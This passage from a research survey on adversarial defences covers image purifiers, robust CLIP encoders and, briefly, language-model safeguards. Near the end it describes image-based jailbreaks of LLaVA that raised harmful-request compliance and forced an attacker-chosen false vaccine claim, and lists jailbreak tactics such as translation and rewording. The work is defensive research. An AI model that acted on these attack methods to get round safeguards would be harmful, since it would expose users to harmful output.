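- **Class label:** the classifier's loss on g(x′), given the correct label.

The pixel version did worst by far, because the small errors it left in the image grew from layer to layer in the classifier. The class-label version did best when the attacker used the same networks that supplied the training perturbations. The logit version did slightly better than the class-label version when the attacker used a network left out of training, and it also did better on clean images. Class labels helped most against attacks close to the training ones. Both groups of attacks stayed within the norm and budgets used in training, so they were foreseen in the strict sense.

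In these tests the attacker ignored the denoiser. Athalye and Carlini (2018) attacked the denoiser and classifier together in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* and reduced accuracy to 0%.

A pixel loss can work better with a different purifier. *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (Chen and Lu, 2025) discusses DISCO, whose only training loss is the ℓ1 distance between the cleaned image and the original. DISCO trains only on attacked images but keeps reasonable accuracy on clean ones. Chen and Lu suggest that such a purifier learns to subtract a typical perturbation and does the same to clean images, which changes them very little. To check this, they subtracted PGD perturbations from clean CIFAR-10 images. An undefended ResNet-18 still labelled 89.9% of them correctly, compared with the 95.2% expected from perfect restoration.

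Chen and Lu also found that their own purifier, trained with this kind of loss, changed clean ImageNet images less than DiffPure did. It scored 0.93 on a standard measure of structural similarity, where 1 means identical, while DiffPure scored 0.73. Diffusion models pull unusual images, such as recoloured ones, towards their training data, and ordinary clean accuracy can miss the resulting errors. But Chen and Lu study attackers who do not adapt to the purifier, so their results don't show that it would withstand an attack like Athalye and Carlini's.

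### Perturbing features without labels

The guided denoiser's logit loss needs no labels, but it ties the purifier to one classifier's classes. Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2020), in *A Self-supervised Approach for Adversarial Robustness*, avoided this dependence with the Neural Representation Purifier (NRP). They compute both the perturbations and the main training loss from the features of VGG, an older image classifier, with its weights fixed.

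To perturb an image x, the training program adds random noise and then pushes the features as far as possible from those of the original:

maximise ‖F(x′) − F(x)‖ subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

F gives the output of one of VGG's middle layers, and the search takes the same kind of steps as PGD. The search uses no class labels, though VGG learned its features from labelled photographs.

The purifier P then learns to reverse the damage by minimising a weighted sum:

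loss = ‖F(P(x′)) − F(x)‖ + 0.01 · ‖P(x′) − x‖₂ + 0.005 · (critic's loss)

The critic is another network, trained to distinguish cleaned images from originals, which pushes the purifier to restore fine texture. Naseer and colleagues left out the direct connection from input to output that many image-restoration networks have, because it could carry the perturbation through. They trained on 25,000 photographs and found that training failed without the feature term.

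The choice of perturbation mattered too. Training the same purifier on Gaussian noise did not protect against strong transferred attacks. Training on FGSM perturbations worked better than training on noise, but not as well as training on the feature attack.

The next table compares NRP with Liao and colleagues' denoiser, each placed in front of the same adversarially trained ImageNet classifier. It gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, so lower is better. The attacker computed each perturbation on several other networks, with an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255.

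| Attack | Guided denoiser | NRP |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 4.9 | 3.7 |
| FGSM with momentum, many steps | 38.6 | 10.1 |
| The same, with random resizing of the image | 57.7 | 11.4 |
| The same, also made insensitive to small shifts | 82.6 | 31.9 |

The two purifiers perform almost equally against FGSM, but the denoiser's protection disappears as the attacks transfer better between networks, even though the norm and budget stay the same. Testing on FGSM alone would have missed nearly all of this difference.

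Naseer and colleagues then used one trained purifier for three tasks. The attack used a network to generate perturbations, again limited to 16/255. The detection and segmentation results are given as average precision, a score out of 100 for finding and outlining objects.

| Task | No attack | No attack, purified | Attack | Attack, purified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 97.8 | 95.6 | 30.9 | 96.0 |
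| Object detection | 59.9 | 54.4 | 8.1 | 50.3 |
| Segmentation | 56.8 | 51.3 | 7.3 | 47.3 |

An adversarially trained classifier can't be used in an object detector without further training, so being able to reuse the purifier is an advantage. Reusing it lowers scores on clean images by about 5.5 points in detection and segmentation.

The evaluation of NRP again limited what the attacker knew. In the hardest test, the attacker knew NRP's training method and data, trained a similar purifier, and attacked through that substitute. NRP reduced the attack's success rate against one classifier from 74.2% to about 20%. However, the attacker took only ten steps, treated the substitute purifier as if it returned its input unchanged, and never had NRP's weights. NRP is a differentiable network, so an attacker with its weights could compute exact gradients through it, as Athalye and Carlini did with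 the guided denoiser. Until someone reports such a test, a defender should rely on NRP only against attackers who cannot get or closely imitate the purifier.

### AToP and the classifier's labelled loss

Lin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Training on Purification (AToP)*, put labels into the purifier's own loss. They start with a network pre-trained to fill in missing parts of images and place a random transform t before it. The transform can take three forms:

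- **Mask:** hide a quarter of the image in small patches.
- **Noise and mask:** add Gaussian noise, then hide patches.
- **Full regeneration:** make four noisy copies with different patches hidden, and build the final image only from pixels that the purifier filled in.

The transform is meant to destroy the perturbation whatever its pattern. Fine-tuning then adjusts the purifier g so that the fixed classifier f gives correct answers:

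loss = (original loss of g) + 0.1 · cross-entropy( f(g(t(x′))), y )

AToP creates the attacked images x′ with FGSM, which perturbs images to increase the labelled term of the loss. In AToP's loss formula, the original loss compares the output with x′, not with the clean image, so only the labelled term penalises output that keeps the perturbation. NRP and CARSO instead use the clean image as the target.

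Each cell in the table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 before and after fine-tuning. The attack used 20 steps of PGD with perturbations of up to 1 in the ℓ2 norm, which was not used in fine-tuning.

| Transform | Clean | ℓ2 attack |
|---|---|---|
| Mask | 93.4 → 93.4 | 15.0 → 22.5 |
| Noise and mask | 84.2 → 90.0 | 63.1 → 68.8 |
| Full regeneration | 76.0 → 80.0 | 26.2 → 41.6 |

Fine-tuning never reduced clean accuracy in these experiments, and it recovered much of the clean accuracy lost to the stronger transforms. Some of that gain comes from the labels alone. When Lin and colleagues fine-tuned on clean images instead of attacked ones, clean accuracy was even higher, but robust accuracy was lower.

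Fine-tuning gave larger gains against AutoAttack. With a WideResNet-28-10 and the best transform, it raised accuracy from 59.6% to 72.9% under ℓ∞ changes of 8/255, and from 63.7% to 80.5% under ℓ2 changes of 0.5. On CIFAR-100, the ℓ∞ gain was only 4.7 points. In a wider comparison using a ResNet-50, AToP's accuracy was 71.2% under ℓ∞, 73.4% under ℓ2 changes of 1 and 56.4% under StAdv. DiffPure's original figures were one to three points lower. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of the random transform.

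All these accuracies are probably too high. Lin and colleagues' PGD tests treated the purifier as if it returned its input unchanged, an approximation that greatly overstated DiffPure's robustness. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the fine-tuned noise-and-mask version scored higher under 1,000 steps of PGD (82.0%) than under one-step FGSM (75.2%), a sign of gradient masking. The improvement from fine-tuning may still be real, but its size is uncertain.

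Training time depends heavily on the purifier. Fine-tuning on 1,000 images took 62 seconds with the network above and 144 minutes with a diffusion model, about 140 times as long. The same team therefore later designed a separate diffusion purifier, the one whose accuracy fell from 78.1% to 66.4% under the PGD test also used on CARSO.

### ADBM, a diffusion purifier trained on perturbations

Li and colleagues found a cheaper way to fine-tune a diffusion purifier. Their adversarial diffusion bridge model (ADBM) changes what the network has to predict. DiffPure's network learns only to estimate the Gaussian noise z added to clean images, whereas ADBM's training images also contain the perturbation δ:

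x_t = √α_t · x + √(1 − α_t) · z + c_t · δ

Here t is the noise level and α_t falls as t rises. The factor c_t is chosen to fade the perturbation out along the way:

c_t = α_T(1 − α_t) / ( √α_t · (1 − α_T) )

At the starting noise level T, c_t equals √α_T, so x_T is exactly a noisy version of the attacked image. At t = 0, c_t is zero and only the clean image remains. The network learns to estimate

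z + c_t · δ / √(1 − α_t)

If its estimate is perfect, subtracting it removes both the noise and the perturbation. This training differs from ordinary diffusion training only in the terms with δ, so Li and colleagues could start from a trained diffusion model. They fine-tuned it for 30,000 steps, about a tenth of the original training.

They also proved that, if the reverse process takes a single step, the expected squared distance between the purified and clean images is at most a constant times the training loss. DiffPure's corresponding bound cannot fall below the size of the perturbation. But the new bound is small only if the loss is low on the perturbation being purified, and a low average loss on the training attacks does not ensure a low loss on a different kind of attack.

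The training program finds δ with three steps of PGD within an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. It passes the partly purified image to a fixed classifier and increases the loss on the correct label. Unlike CARSO's training attacks, which target only the classifier, these attacks go through the purifier and change as it learns. To avoid averaging over many random draws, the program draws t and z once per training step and keeps them fixed during the attack.

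Labels therefore influence the perturbations but not the target the network learns to predict. Li and colleagues tested how much this matters by instead finding δ from the diffusion loss, which needs neither a classifier nor labels. The table adds ADBM to the earlier CIFAR-10 comparison of DiffPure with adversarial training, under the same attacks and budgets (8/255 in ℓ∞, 12 in ℓ1 and 1 in ℓ2).

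| Defence | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | Average under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training on ℓ∞ | 93.3 | 70.7 | 8.5 | 29.0 | 36.1 |
| DiffPure | 92.5 | 42.2 | 44.3 | 60.8 | 49.1 |
| ADBM, δ found without a classifier | not reported here | 44.0 | 44.9 | 61.4 | 50.1 |
| ADBM, δ found through the classifier | 91.9 | 47.7 | 49.6 | 63.3 | 53.5 |

ADBM gained 4.4 points on average over DiffPure with the classifier, but only one point without it, which is within the variation between repeated tests. The classifier was not enough by itself, since the average fell to 50.2% when Li and colleagues let either t or z vary during the attack.

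The experiment also leaves open whether ADBM needs human labels. The undefended classifier labels 97.0% of clean images correctly, so its predictions could probably replace the human labels with little loss. Li and colleagues did not try this and instead removed the classifier completely.

The gain under ℓ1, which ADBM never trained on, was about as large as the gain under ℓ∞. On ImageNet-100, ADBM beat DiffPure by about three points under each norm and by 2.2 points on clean images. It also beat DiffPure by 0.5 to 4.3 points on four black-box attacks without a norm bound. Training on one kind of perturbation thus did not harm protection against others, perhaps because fine-tuning preserved most of the diffusion model's general denoising ability.

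But the improvement against the training attack is modest, and ADBM's accuracy under ℓ∞ is still 23 points below that of the adversarially trained classifier. Like DiffPure, ADBM also scores lower under ℓ∞ and ℓ1 than the WideResNet-70-16 that Croce and Hein fine-tuned on both norms, though the evaluations used different attacks.

One ADBM purifier can work with several classifiers. Li and colleagues trained it with a WideResNet-70-16 and then used it with two other classifiers. With a WideResNet-28-10, average accuracy under attack was 52.9%, compared with 53.1% for a purifier trained with that network. With a vision transformer, the figures were 43.2% and 45.1%.

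### Newer purifiers and the attacks used to test them

*DBLP* (Huang, Alsinglawi and Al-qudah, 2025) combines the same fading perturbation with a consistency model, a diffusion model retrained to jump to the final image in very few steps. It works on a compressed version of the image and uses a map of its edges to keep fine detail. The training perturbations come from 100 steps of PGD against a ResNet-50, using its labelled loss at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. Purifying an ImageNet image takes about 0.2 seconds, compared with 53 seconds for the original DiffPure in the same tests.

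Huang and colleagues report that DBLP reaches 94.8% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, and 58.4%, 64.4% and 59.4% under ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks. The ℓ2 figure is lower than ADBM's. On ImageNet, accuracy fell only from 78.2% on clean images to 75.6% under PGD at 4/255 and 74.2% at 8/255. Doubling the attack budget should lower accuracy much more than this. Lin and colleagues' diffusion purifier scored 45.9% in the same comparison, but that score was measured under PGD that averaged gradients over random draws. DBLP's ImageNet scores are therefore weak evidence of robustness to an attacker who knows the purifier, and the evidence for its speed is stronger.

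Dou, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *AMRM-Pure*, tested their purifier with the exact-gradient PGD that Li and colleagues recommend. They use a network trained to reconstruct hidden patches of an image from the visible ones. A perturbation misleads the network about which visible patches are relevant, so the reconstruction gets worse. To purify an image, AMRM-Pure repeatedly changes the pixels to lower the reconstruction loss:

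new x = clip( x − λ · sign(∇ reconstruction loss) )

This basic version trains without attacks or labels. Dou and colleagues then fine-tuned the network with a classification loss, following AToP. Each cell below gives accuracy before and after this fine-tuning. MAE is a masked autoencoder and MaskDiT is a diffusion model trained with masking. The CIFAR budgets are 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 1 in ℓ2, and the ImageNet budgets are 4/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2.

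| Images and network | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, MAE | 88.6 → 90.1 | 40.5 → 45.2 | 53.5 → 60.7 |
| CIFAR-10, MaskDiT | 92.0 → 93.1 | 50.6 → 62.1 | 64.5 → 73.6 |
| CIFAR-100, MaskDiT | 70.0 → 69.9 | 24.4 → 29.9 | 36.5 → 43.3 |
| ImageNet, MaskDiT | 75.5 → 79.5 | 32.3 → 36.9 | 45.6 → 51.2 |

Labelled fine-tuning raised accuracy under every attack tested and almost never reduced clean accuracy. It used ℓ∞ attacks, but accuracy usually rose at least as much under ℓ2 attacks as under ℓ∞ ones. The fine-tuned MaskDiT purifier kept 65.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under ℓ1 perturbations of size 12, compared with 49.6% for ADBM. These are the best results so far for a purifier in this kind of test, and they support AToP's idea under a stronger attack than Lin and colleagues used.

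However, the purification step is hard to attack properly. The sign function has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so an exact gradient passes through each step as if the step had not changed the image. Dou and colleagues report 85.4% under an attack that treats the purifier this way and 62.1% under their main attack, so the main attack evidently found a better direction. An attacker who replaced the sign with a smooth function might do better still. For the same purifier and a WideResNet-70-16, they also report two different results under ℓ2 changes, 69.6% in one test and 75.5% in another.

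The attack used for evaluation can determine whether a purifier outperforms adversarial training. Under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, the fine-tuned MaskDiT purifier scored 75.8%, while the best adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10 in the comparison scored 63.4%. Under PGD with averaged gradients, the purifier's accuracy was 62.1%, slightly below that classifier's. AToP's 72.9% was also measured under AutoAttack and could be too high by a similar amount.

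### The trade-off with labelled adversarial training

The next table compares three purifiers with a WideResNet-70-16 trained on labelled ℓ∞ attacks. Accuracies are for CIFAR-10 at the budgets in the ADBM table. Results for the adversarially trained classifier and AToP are under AutoAttack, which is a weaker test for AToP, and results for ADBM are under exact-gradient PGD.

| | Adversarial training | NRP | ADBM | AToP |
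|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where training uses labels | Attacks and loss | Nowhere, except in VGG's earlier training | Attacks only | Attacks and loss |
| Who sets the threat model | Whoever trains the classifier | The purifier's designer, through the budget and VGG | The purifier's designer | The purifier's designer |
| Dependence on the attacked classifier | The defence is the classifier | None in training | Perturbations come from it, but the purifier transfers well | Attacks and loss come from it |
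| Known attack, ℓ∞ | 70.7 | Transferred attacks only, on ImageNet | 47.7 | 71.2 |
| Attacks not used in training | ℓ1 8.5, ℓ2 29.0 | Good against transferred attacks | ℓ1 49.6, ℓ2 63.3 | ℓ2 73.4, StAdv 56.4 |
| Clean accuracy | 93.3 | 2.2 points lost on ImageNet | 91.9 | 89.1 |
| Training | Whole classifier, with about 50 million generated images | 25,000 images, four GPUs | 30,000 fine-tuning steps | About one minute per 1,000 images |
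| Cost per image in use | Classifier only | One extra network | 0.06 to 0.25 seconds | One extra network, or several passes with full regeneration |

None of the purifiers in this section needs a robust classifier, so their designers can avoid adopting a threat model that someone else chose for training one. However, an ordinary classifier offers no protection of its own if an attacker gets past the purifier.

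For a known ℓ∞ attacker, adversarial training has the best-tested result and requires no extra computation when classifying an image. Purifiers do better when the attacker may use another norm and the defender cannot retrain the classifier. AMRM-Pure's results suggest that a purifier may also nearly match adversarial training on the known attack, but those results are recent and the method is slow. With MaskDiT, the fine-tuned version took about 30 seconds for a batch of 32 CIFAR-10 images, more than twice as long as DiffPure.

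### Adversarial training with fewer labels

The saving in labels is also smaller than the table suggests, because adversarial training can use unlabelled images too. With only 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels, Uesato and colleagues came within 1.4 points of fully labelled adversarial training.

In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) kept all the CIFAR-10 labels and added 500,000 unlabelled photographs, with pseudo-labels from an ordinary classifier. Adversarial training on the combined set raised robust accuracy more than five points above the previous best. Extra unlabelled images can therefore improve a classifier that already has a full labelled set, as well as make up for missing labels.

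Both methods still need some labels, or a classifier that can supply pseudo-labels. A defender who has downloaded an accurate classifier could adversarially fine-tune it on its own predictions for unlabelled images, so a lack of labels is seldom enough reason to prefer a purifier. There is a stronger reason when the defender cannot retrain the system, or when one purifier could protect several systems that perform different tasks.

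## Robust image encoders trained with and without labels

A defender can also protect several systems at once with a robust encoder. An encoder turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which other programs use in place of the image. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), one of the most widely reused encoders.

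CLIP consists of an image encoder φ and a text encoder ψ. Its developers trained both on 400 million images with captions, so that an image's embedding points in nearly the same direction as its own caption's and away from those of other captions. To classify an image x, a program writes a phrase t_k for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the class with the highest cosine similarity:

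s_k(x) = cos( φ(x), ψ(t_k) )

CLIP can classify images for a new task given only the names of the classes, which is called zero-shot classification. Many vision-language models, which describe pictures and answer questions about them, also use CLIP's image encoder with its weights frozen.

### Two objectives for the same encoder

Mao, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, made CLIP's image encoder more robust with text-guided contrastive adversarial training (TeCoA). TeCoA fine-tunes the encoder on attacked images x′ and their class labels y:

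min over φ of E over (x, y) of [ max over x′ of −log( exp(s_y(x′)) / Σ_k exp(s_k(x′)) ) ]

Here ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε, and the text encoder stays fixed. The search for x′ and the training loss both use the label. According to the survey *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025), standard adversarial training breaks the match between images and text that zero-shot classification needs, so TeCoA trains against the embeddings of the class phrases.

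Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, proposed a version without labels, called FARE (fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings). It keeps a frozen copy φ₀ of the original encoder and minimises

min over φ of E over x of [ max over x′ of ‖φ(x′) − φ₀(x)‖² ]

The attack moves the image's embedding as far as it can from the original encoder's embedding of the clean image, and training reduces that distance. FARE needs neither class labels nor the text encoder, though the original encoder φ₀ was trained on captioned images.

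If FARE's loss is small for an image, its similarity to any text t also changes little:

| cos(φ(x′), ψ(t)) − cos(φ₀(x), ψ(t)) | ≤ 2 · ‖φ(x′) − φ₀(x)‖ / ‖φ₀(x)‖

Schlarmann and colleagues prove this bound for clean images, and the same proof works for attacked ones. The bound also covers classes not included in fine-tuning, but it is useful only for images on which the loss is small.

### Accuracy on ImageNet and on other datasets

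Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned the same CLIP encoder, a ViT-L/14, with each method for two epochs on ImageNet, using ten PGD steps per image. This took about 0.2% of the computation of CLIP's original training. They also improved TeCoA's training settings, which raised its ImageNet accuracy under attack from 35.8% to 53.2% on a smaller encoder trained at 1/255, so TeCoA is not a weak baseline for FARE.

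They tested each encoder with two PGD variants from AutoAttack on 1,000 images per dataset. "Others" is the average over 13 datasets not used in fine-tuning.

| Encoder and training budget | ImageNet clean | ImageNet, 2/255 | ImageNet, 4/255 | Others clean | Others, 2/255 | Others, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 73.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 80.2 | 62.3 | 37.3 | 60.0 | 43.6 | 27.0 |
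| FARE, 2/255 | 74.2 | 46.1 | 16.6 | 67.0 | 43.1 | 20.5 |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 75.2 | 60.6 | 44.3 | 54.2 | 42.3 | 31.9 |
| FARE, 4/255 | 70.4 | 52.4 | 33.3 | 61.1 | 45.9 | 32.4 |

On ImageNet, training with labels gave a clear advantage. Under attack at the training budget, TeCoA led FARE by 16 points at 2/255 and 11 points at 4/255. On the other datasets, FARE was about seven points more accurate on clean images, and the two methods were almost equal under these attacks.

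FARE's half-point lead over TeCoA at 4/255 comes almost entirely from one dataset, PCAM, which has two classes of tissue image. Both encoders score 50% on its clean images, which is no better than guessing. Under attack, FARE scores 50.2% on PCAM and TeCoA scores 44.0%. Without PCAM, FARE averages 31.0% and TeCoA 30.9%.

### Why labels help on one task and hurt on others

TeCoA's loss depends only on how an image compares with the phrases for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Training can therefore focus the encoder on differences between those classes, and the labels can correct CLIP's mistakes. This explains how TeCoA at 2/255 exceeded the original CLIP's clean accuracy on ImageNet. FARE trains the encoder to match CLIP's original embeddings, including their mistakes, and its loss gives the same weight to changes in the embedding whether or not they affect ImageNet classification.

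TeCoA's loss does not preserve distinctions outside its training labels. At a training budget of 2/255, clean accuracy on a dataset of car models fell from 77.9% to 50.1% with TeCoA and to 70.5% with FARE. Schlarmann and colleagues also measured the average squared distance between each encoder's outputs and the original encoder's on clean ImageNet images. It was 237 for TeCoA and 33 for FARE at 2/255, and 293 and 48 at 4/255.

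FARE preserves the original embedding only on images similar to those used in fine-tuning. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, clean accuracy fell from 62.6% to 25.4% with FARE at 2/255, slightly below TeCoA's 26.1%. Since FARE needs no labels, a defender who expects satellite images could add some to the fine-tuning set.

According to *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025), FARE is less robust than its labelled counterparts because keeping more of the original embedding also keeps more of its sensitivity to small changes. Another team found the same pattern in *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026). On photographs of pets, for example, FARE had 79.4% clean and 31.1% robust accuracy, while TeCoA had 62.1% and 38.4%.

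Training with labels does not always hurt performance on a new task, however. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* tested the ViT-L/14 encoders trained at 4/255 on judging which of two pictures looks more like a third. TeCoA agreed with people on 89.1% of clean examples, FARE on 87.2% and the original CLIP on 81.7%.

### What a vision-language model inherits

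LLaVA is a vision-language model that feeds the output of CLIP's image encoder through a small connecting network into a language model. Schlarmann and colleagues replaced the encoder without retraining the rest of LLaVA. The table gives LLaVA's results on captioning (a score for agreement with human captions, which can exceed 100) and on questions about pictures (accuracy in percent).

| Encoder and training budget | Captions clean | Captions, 2/255 | Captions, 4/255 | Questions clean | Questions, 2/255 | Questions, 4/255 |
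|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 74.5 | 2.9 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 98.4 | 44.2 | 30.3 | 66.9 | 33.8 | 21.8 |
| FARE, 2/255 | 109.9 | 53.6 | 31.0 | 71.7 | 34.9 | 23.0 |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 88.3 | 50.9 | 35.3 | 63.2 | 41.0 | 31.7 |
| FARE, 4/255 | 102.4 | 57.1 | 40.9 | 68.3 | 40.7 | 30.5 |

FARE did better than TeCoA on clean inputs throughout and on captions under attack, while FARE and TeCoA were close on questions under attack. Part of FARE's lead comes from the test setup, which keeps LLaVA's original connecting network. That network learned to use the original embeddings, including their lengths, but TeCoA can change those lengths freely because cosine similarity ignores them. Schlarmann and colleagues note that retraining the connecting network could fix this, but they did not test it. Their results therefore favour FARE for a builder who wants to replace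 only the encoder.

They also tried to make LLaVA output an exact sentence chosen by the attacker, such as a false claim about vaccines, using 10,000 attack steps. With the original encoder, the attack succeeded on all 150 attempts at 2/255 and at 4/255. With either encoder trained at 4/255, it never succeeded. Although these encoders prevented the attacker from choosing LLaVA's output, the ordinary attack at 4/255 still reduced caption quality by more than half.

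A robust encoder's weaker performance on clean images also carries over to models built on it. In a test of whether LLaVA reports objects that are not in the picture, its score fell from 84.5 with the original encoder to 76.3 with FARE and 72.2 with TeCoA, both trained at 4/255.

Models that share an encoder also share its weaknesses. OpenFlamingo uses the same CLIP encoder as LLaVA with a different language model, and adversarial images crafted against LLaVA reduced its caption score from 79.7 to 8.3. With a FARE encoder, OpenFlamingo scored at least 75.7 on the same images. But those images were crafted against a model with the undefended encoder, and images crafted against the public FARE weights would probably lower the score more.

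### Budgets and norms outside the training set

A downloaded encoder, like the robust classifiers on RobustBench, was trained against a threat model that someone else chose. FARE seems to lose more accuracy than TeCoA when attacks exceed the training budget. On the 13 other datasets, the two encoders trained at 2/255 were within half a point of each other under attacks of that size, but at 4/255 FARE was 6.5 points behind. A smaller pair trained at 1/255 showed the same pattern. FARE's accuracy fell from 38.0% at 1/255 to 2.9% at 4/255, while TeCoA's fell from 38.2% to 9.6%.

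Much larger budgets matter for jailbreaks, which make a model comply with harmful requests, because the attacker does not need to hide the change. Schlarmann and colleagues tested LLaVA on 40 harmful prompts, paired with images perturbed by up to 64/255. On unperturbed images, the model complied with 12 to 14 prompts. With the robust encoders, which were trained at 4/255, it complied with 14 to 16 at perturbations of 16/255 and 32/255. At 64/255, it complied with 23 prompts with either robust encoder and 36 with the original encoder. Schlarmann and colleagues caution that this test is preliminary and may overestimate robustness.

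The picture-comparison test gives some evidence about robustness to a change of norm. Under ℓ2 changes of size 3, FARE's accuracy was 52.2% and TeCoA's was 72.1%, compared with 65.4% and 74.9% under the ℓ∞ changes used in training. FARE's weakness under ℓ2 may be specific to that encoder, since on a smaller one FARE's accuracy was 70.6%, though still below TeCoA's 79.7%.

Attacks that concentrate their changes succeed more often. In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) computed single perturbations that fool many CLIP encoders on almost any image, without using the encoder under attack. Against TeCoA encoders trained at 2/255, the ℓ∞ version succeeded 6.6% of the time on average, the ℓ2 version 27.0% and a patch covering part of the image 95.8%.

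Robust encoders can also do worse on unusual images that no attacker has optimised. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) tested robust and ordinary CLIP on such images in classification, segmentation and question answering, and the robust version did worse in most cases.

### CLIPure and a missing gradient

*CLIPure* (2025) proposes to avoid both adversarial training and the choice of attacks by cleaning the embedding instead of the image. It leaves CLIP unchanged and, for each input, moves the embedding z in ten steps towards values that are more probable for a natural image:

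new u = u + η · ∇ log p(z)

Here u is the direction of z, and η is the step size. One version, CLIPure-Diff, estimates the probability p with the image generator DALL-E 2's diffusion model of CLIP embeddings. The other, CLIPure-Cos, uses the cosine similarity between z and the embedding of the phrase "a photo of a.", with no class name. CLIPure-Cos takes only 1.14 times as long as CLIP alone.

The first results for CLIPure-Cos seemed to make adversarial training unnecessary. The method reached 91.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ changes of 8/255. On ImageNet at 4/255, it reached 72.6%, compared with 44.3% for TeCoA and 33.3% for FARE.

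A later version of the paper reports that these scores came from gradient masking. Each cleaning step uses a gradient, so an attack through the defence needs the gradient of that gradient. A software setting had left out this second gradient, so the attack could not account for how the cleaning changes with the image. CLIPure-Diff's higher score at 4/255 than at 2/255 on the car dataset had been a warning sign.

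| Defence | Attack, ℓ∞ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPure-Cos | Original AutoAttack test, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 91.1 |
| CLIPure-Cos | Square Attack, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 3.3 |
| CLIPure-Diff | Original AutoAttack test, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 88.0 |
| CLIPure-Diff | Square Attack, average of 13 datasets, 8/255 | About 59 |
| CLIPure-Diff | Gradient attack that treats the cleaning as leaving its input unchanged | 0.1 |

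CLIPure-Cos fails because it hardly cleans anything. The gradient of a cosine similarity is always at right angles to the embedding, and the steps are so large that the embedding swings back and forth. After an even number of steps, it points in nearly its original direction. This also explains why clean accuracy was as good as CLIP's.

CLIPure-Diff resists Square Attack, which uses no gradients, but its 0.1% score makes it unsuitable against attackers who have CLIP's public weights. The paper's closing summary still calls it robust, and its abstract gives the original scores. FARE and TeCoA also score below 5% under Square Attack in the new tests, but those figures are unreliable. The clean accuracies listed for both are almost identical to undefended CLIP's, which suggests that the test did not use the robust weights.

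Cleaning the embedding is difficult because the image budget hardly limits how far an attack can move it. Changes of 4/255 moved the undefended encoder's embedding by an average squared distance of 904, compared with 82 for FARE trained at that budget. An attacker may therefore be able to produce an embedding that looks natural but belongs to the wrong class.

Other defences that act on CLIP at test time have problems like CLIPure's. *You Don't Protect if You Don't Expect* examined six recent ones and found that all of them fail under basic adaptive attacks. They rely on a measurement meant to separate clean images from attacked ones, and an attacker can manipulate that measurement.

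### Newer robust encoders

Recent training methods mostly try to keep the benefit of text without tying the encoder to a fixed list of classes. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) replaces class labels with detailed captions. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) argues that fine-tuning on a labelled classification dataset departs too far from CLIP's original training and limits how well robustness transfers, so it fine-tunes on captioned images instead.

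*Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares these methods after fine-tuning them all on CC3M, a collection of captioned web images. TeCoA still had lower clean accuracy than FARE on nearly every dataset. The caption-guided method from *Quality Text, Robust Vision* was about level with FARE, and the 2026 paper's own text-guided method had higher clean accuracy than FARE on nearly every dataset. TeCoA therefore seems to lose clean accuracy more because its target is narrow than because it uses supervision.

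Of the two original methods, only unlabelled training works for encoders with no matching text encoder. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* applied FARE to DINO, an encoder trained on images alone. In the picture-comparison test, accuracy under ℓ∞ changes of 4/255 rose from 1.1% to 72.2%, and clean accuracy rose from 90.2% to 90.9%.

Larger robust models offer another starting point. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether a linear map could convert the features of robust image models into CLIP embeddings. The map worked well for two very large adversarially trained models, AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G, which kept strong zero-shot accuracy. Medium-sized classifiers trained adversarially on ImageNet alone were much less suitable. The two groups differ in training data as well as size, so the comparison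 does not show which matters more.

None of these image encoders protects the text a user types. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) argues that CLIP needs a robust text encoder too, since an attacker may change characters in the text instead of pixels in the image.

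## Safeguards for language models

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but a jailbreak can still get a harmful answer. An attacker can translate a request, reword it, or hide it in a longer task, and no norm measures how far the new prompt is from the original. The defender therefore cannot define the allowed set N(x) with a formula and a budget, but still has to choose which attacks to train against.

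### Perturbing activations instead of words

Latent adversarial training avoids the problem by attacking the network's internal activations. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, tested it against failures for which the developer has no examples. Let h be the layers before a chosen point in the network and r the layers after it. The objective is

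min over θ of E over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss( r(h(x) + δ), y ) ]

Latent adversarial training is Mądry and colleagues' min-max problem with δ added to the activations instead of the input. PGD searches for δ, and the program clips the perturbed activations to their range in the current batch. The developer still needs ordinary inputs with correct outputs, but not the inputs that trigger a failure.

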